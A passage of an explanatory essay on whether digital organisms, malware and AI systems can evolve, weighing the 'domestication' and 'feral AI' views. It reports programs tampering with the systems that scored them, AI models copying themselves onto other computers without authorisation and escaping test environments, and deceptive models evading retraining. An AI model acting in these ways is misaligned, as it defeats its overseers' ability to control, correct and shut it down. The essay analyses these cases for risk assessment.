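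Ray's accounts of Tierra, Ofria's story and the Google paper describe no organism that left its virtual machine, although an escape in another experiment could have gone unreported. The closest cases come from searches whose candidates were ordinary programs. One GenProg candidate deleted the files that held the correct output, and a FunSearch program changed the answer stored in the computer's memory. Both interfered with the system that scored them, but neither copied itself into it.

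### Whether malware evolves

Computer viruses already run on real machines, so they don't need to escape. In *Darwin Inside the Machines* (2011), Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami ask whether malware (malicious software) could evolve without the people who write it. Their survey covers malware up to about 2008. Attackers created more than 700,000 malicious programs in 2007, and as far as the researchers knew, people had designed all of them.

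Malware replicates, and security software could supply the selection, since programs it detects leave fewer copies. Malware mostly lacks useful variation. Many viruses rewrite their own code as they spread so that scanners can't recognise them, but the rewritten code does the same thing. Iliopoulos and colleagues call this "cryptic variation". A scanner that checks a virus's behaviour rather than its code will catch every version.

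They conclude that such viruses never differ in reproductive success, but some of their own examples show that this is slightly too strong. One copy of a virus from the W95/CIH family suffered chance damage to a part of its code that it didn't need. It could still replicate, but most scanners no longer recognised it. An error in Microsoft Word randomly corrupted viruses hidden in documents and created thousands of variants, which could survive as long as one copying command stayed intact. Viruses also infected worms without anyone planning it, and some security products then failed to recognise the worm.

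But these were single steps, and Iliopoulos and colleagues describe no malware that accumulated one improvement after another. This is probably because mutations break computer code so easily. They cite research on digital organisms suggesting that evolution works best when 10% to 40% of mutations are harmless. In the x86 code that ordinary personal computers run, only a fraction of a percent are. The chance that a program still works after five mutations in a row is about 1 in 400 if 30% of mutations are harmless, but 1 in 320 billion if only 0.5% are.

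Iliopoulos and colleagues argue that malware could get round this by picking up pieces of software that already work, instead of mutating single instructions. They predict that detection based on behaviour would then quickly become ineffective. They did not test this, and they mention that earlier attempts at self-evolving malware had failed. Their estimate of how fast malware could evolve is also optimistic. One strain of the bacterium *E. coli* took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on citrate, and they think malware could go through that many generations within weeks. To do so in three weeks, it would need a new generation about every 58 seconds while defenders were trying to remove it. They also accept that evolution might mostly produce harmless forms.

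### Bacteria crossing an antibiotic gradient

Bacteria meet all the conditions that malware does not. In *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, Baym and colleagues (2016) grew *E. coli* on a tray 120 centimetres long and 60 wide, divided into bands. The outer bands contained no antibiotic, and each band further in contained a higher dose, up to thousands of times what ordinary *E. coli* can survive. The bacteria spread inward from the edges until they reached a dose that stopped them. When a mutant appeared that could grow in the next band, its descendants filled that band and stopped at the one after. They reached the middle within about two weeks.

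The bacteria needed the intermediate bands, because no mutant got across when the step up in dose was too steep. Similarly, EQU evolved in Avida only when simpler functions were rewarded. Partial resistance benefited the bacteria immediately in each band, whereas a program gains nothing from getting part of the way out of a virtual machine.

The most resistant bacteria did not always lead the advance. Some highly resistant mutants got stuck behind less resistant ones that had reached the fresh food first. Bacteria can therefore get through this kind of barrier with only enough resistance to cross the next band.

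### Domesticated and feral AI

People who worry about evolution among AI systems disagree about whether it has already begun. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies, and between armed forces, acts on AI systems as natural selection does. Developers copy what succeeds, and cautious ones fall behind. He expects this to favour traits that few people would choose for their own sake, such as deceiving others and gaining power.

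Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that AI development is closer to domestication. They accept that it meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but argue that the people who decide which systems to copy can look ahead and want docile, obedient systems. They consider a process less typically Darwinian the more that intelligent planning directs it. They agree with Hendrycks, however, that superintelligent AI systems could gravely endanger human societies if they went "feral", reproducing without human supervision.

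In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, while in an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They fear that current research is moving from the breeder scenario towards the ecosystem one.

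One objection to comparing AI development with domestication is that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or fur, which didn't affect how easy the animals were to control, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that programmers have improved chess computers for decades without making them harder to control. That is good evidence that skill alone doesn't make a program resist control, but a chess program can act only on a chessboard.

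Another objection is that nobody controls the copying of models that anyone can download and modify. Some people will select for systems that hold users' attention, get past filters or attack other computers. Boudry replies that medieval crops were still domesticated, even though thousands of farmers bred them without any central plan. He seems right that an attacker who picks the most harmful model is a breeder with bad aims. The attacker's intent then explains the result much better than selection without intent does.

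Ofria's experiment poses a problem for the domestication argument, however, because replication rates rose even though his software controlled which mutants survived. A breeder can select only on what a test reveals. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) similarly write that the evaluation of complex AI systems will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning based on what a system does, not how it works. Such testing can miss rare failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have a 90% chance of finding nothing, but a million uses a day would produce about ten failures daily.

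Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders worked for millennia without understanding genetics. But a breeder's misjudgment of a dog affected only that dog, whereas a developer who misjudges a model can run millions of copies of it.

The number of generations is more reassuring, because an Avida population could go through thousands in a day, while AI companies release a few major models a year. Variation among released models isn't random; if it were, selection would take a very long time to discover anything. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for a useful mutation. Evolution would then be faster, but more of it would be due to a designer's foresight.

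### Whether deception pays

Boudry and the trio also disagree about deception. Boudry writes that deceptive traits in biology require no intention and spread because they help the genes behind them leave copies. He argues that once people are using a language model, whether it deceives anyone makes no difference to its future copies. He adds that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively, so deception reduces a model's chances of having successors.

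Companies can retrain models only against the deception they notice. If some goes unnoticed and later models inherit it, retraining acts like the rule that removed visibly fast organisms and left the hidden fast ones. Boudry says that showing this would require deceptive systems to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and deceptiveness to be heritable. Neither side gives an example of this happening between generations of models. Müller and colleagues argue instead that deception is dangerous whether it evolved or emerged from training, because it gives a system leverage over people.

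The Darwin Gödel Machine is the best candidate for open-ended evolution in current research. It keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out programming tasks. It picks one, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version on programming problems. The agents can become better at writing code in the process, and Müller and colleagues see such techniques as moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the test problems, which largely determine which agents produce new versions. The Darwin Gödel Machine is therefore more like the AlphaEvolve searches than like Tierra. Its agents might exploit a flaw in the tests, but they can reproduce only by doing well on those tests.

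### AI systems that copy themselves

Evidence that AI systems can copy themselves has grown quickly. Müller and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues (2025), who reported systems that replicated without explicit prompting, and Air and colleagues (2026), who reported models that broke into other computers on their own and copied themselves there without authorisation. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic warned that small models may be able to replicate on small devices within months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). Anthropic said such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down". In *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Nolan (2026) mentions smart TVs and ovens as possible hosts and describes the models as cheap and freely available.

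Müller and colleagues say that self-copying of this kind is "not yet a consequence of evolution". The models can do it because of what they learned in training. A reader of Boudry's post cites a case in which OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and argues that the models were in effect preserving and replicating themselves. Even if so, this doesn't show evolution. By the reader's account, the models exploited a flaw on their own over a weekend, so no long line of ancestors had to make partial progress first. Containment that would hold an Avida population indefinitely may therefore not work against such models.

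Self-copying could still lead to evolution. Copies with identical weights and instructions have no heritable differences for selection to act on, but differences could arise if copies retrained themselves or rewrote their successors' instructions. A language model is also much better than random mutation at changing a program without breaking it, so the brittleness of code would be less of a barrier to evolution than it is for ordinary computer viruses. If some differences affected how many copies survived, all the conditions for evolution would be met, and attempts to remove the copies would become a source of selection.

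An imperfect measure against evolving programs can work if defenders start early and ways round it are rare, because the population can die out before an evader arises. Müller and colleagues, in a passage that Boudry quotes, therefore go too far when they warn that an imperfect measure against an evolving organism is "bound to undermine its own efficiency", as antibiotics do when bacteria become resistant. Suppose 1,000 copies of a program are at large, and defenders remove them so fast that each makes only half a new copy on average. The population produces 500 new copies, then 250, and so on, about 1,000 in all before it disappears. If one new copy in 100,000 has a change that lets it avoid removal, the chance that one appears in time is about 1%. A population that started with a million copies would produce about a million more, and about ten of them would have such a change.

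Boudry expects that feral AI would be hard to stamp out but would not end the world. He compares it with the contest between computer viruses and security companies, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. But if Iliopoulos and colleagues are right, people have written the programs on both sides of that contest, so it provides little evidence about programs that evolve. His other comparison, that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, is more relevant. That is only a tendency, however, and in Tierra the hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction.

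### Which conditions hold today

Haseltine (2026), in *A New Form Of Life*, asserts that AI systems already reproduce, vary and undergo selection, and are therefore alive. He answers the objection that they depend on data centres by pointing out that viruses depend on cells. But a virus's genome directs the cell to copy it, whereas people normally decide when to copy an AI model. The two differ on the test from *Introduction to Digital Evolution*, because a mutation can leave a virus unable to replicate, but no change to a model's weights stops a company from copying the file.

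| System | Source of variation | What offspring inherit | What determines which variants spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms in Tierra | Random errors and scrambled code | The genome | Their own copying, competition for memory, and the reaper |
| Malware up to about 2008 | Human authors, and occasionally chance damage | The program, often in disguise | Defences and the authors' choices |
| Commercial AI models | Developers, training and other models | Weights, code and data that developers reuse | Developers' and customers' choices |
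| Darwin Gödel Machine | A language model | The parent agent's code | Mostly tests that people chose |
| AI systems that copy themselves | None, if the copies are exact | Weights and instructions | Nothing heritable, if the copies are exact |

Commercial AI models meet Lewontin's conditions in the broad sense, as Boudry and Friederich accept, but people's aims largely take the place of the blind variation and competition found in Tierra. This could change if AI systems come to design their own successors, as in Harris's model. People would still control the systems' reproduction "at least initially", so the systems would gain control over variation before they gained control over selection.

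*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, argues that as people and AI grow more dependent on each other, selection could come to act on them as a single unit. The article calls this question speculative. If that happened, containment would be hard even to define, because people would be part of what was evolving.

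The two sides agree more about policy than about how close the danger is. Müller and colleagues want controls on replication and want developers to treat variants of a model as genetic material. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they think human control over the reproduction of AI systems must be centralised, absolute and complete. Boudry rejects their appeal to the precautionary principle, which he says ignores the benefits lost under a ban. However, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

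Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators can't apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They propose assessing how evolvable a whole system is, including the software around the model. Lewontin's conditions suggest what to measure. Testers could let a system copy itself in isolation, record how often its copies differ, and check whether the differences persist in later copies and change how many copies each line leaves. A system that made only exact copies would score zero for evolvability but could still spread to many computers.
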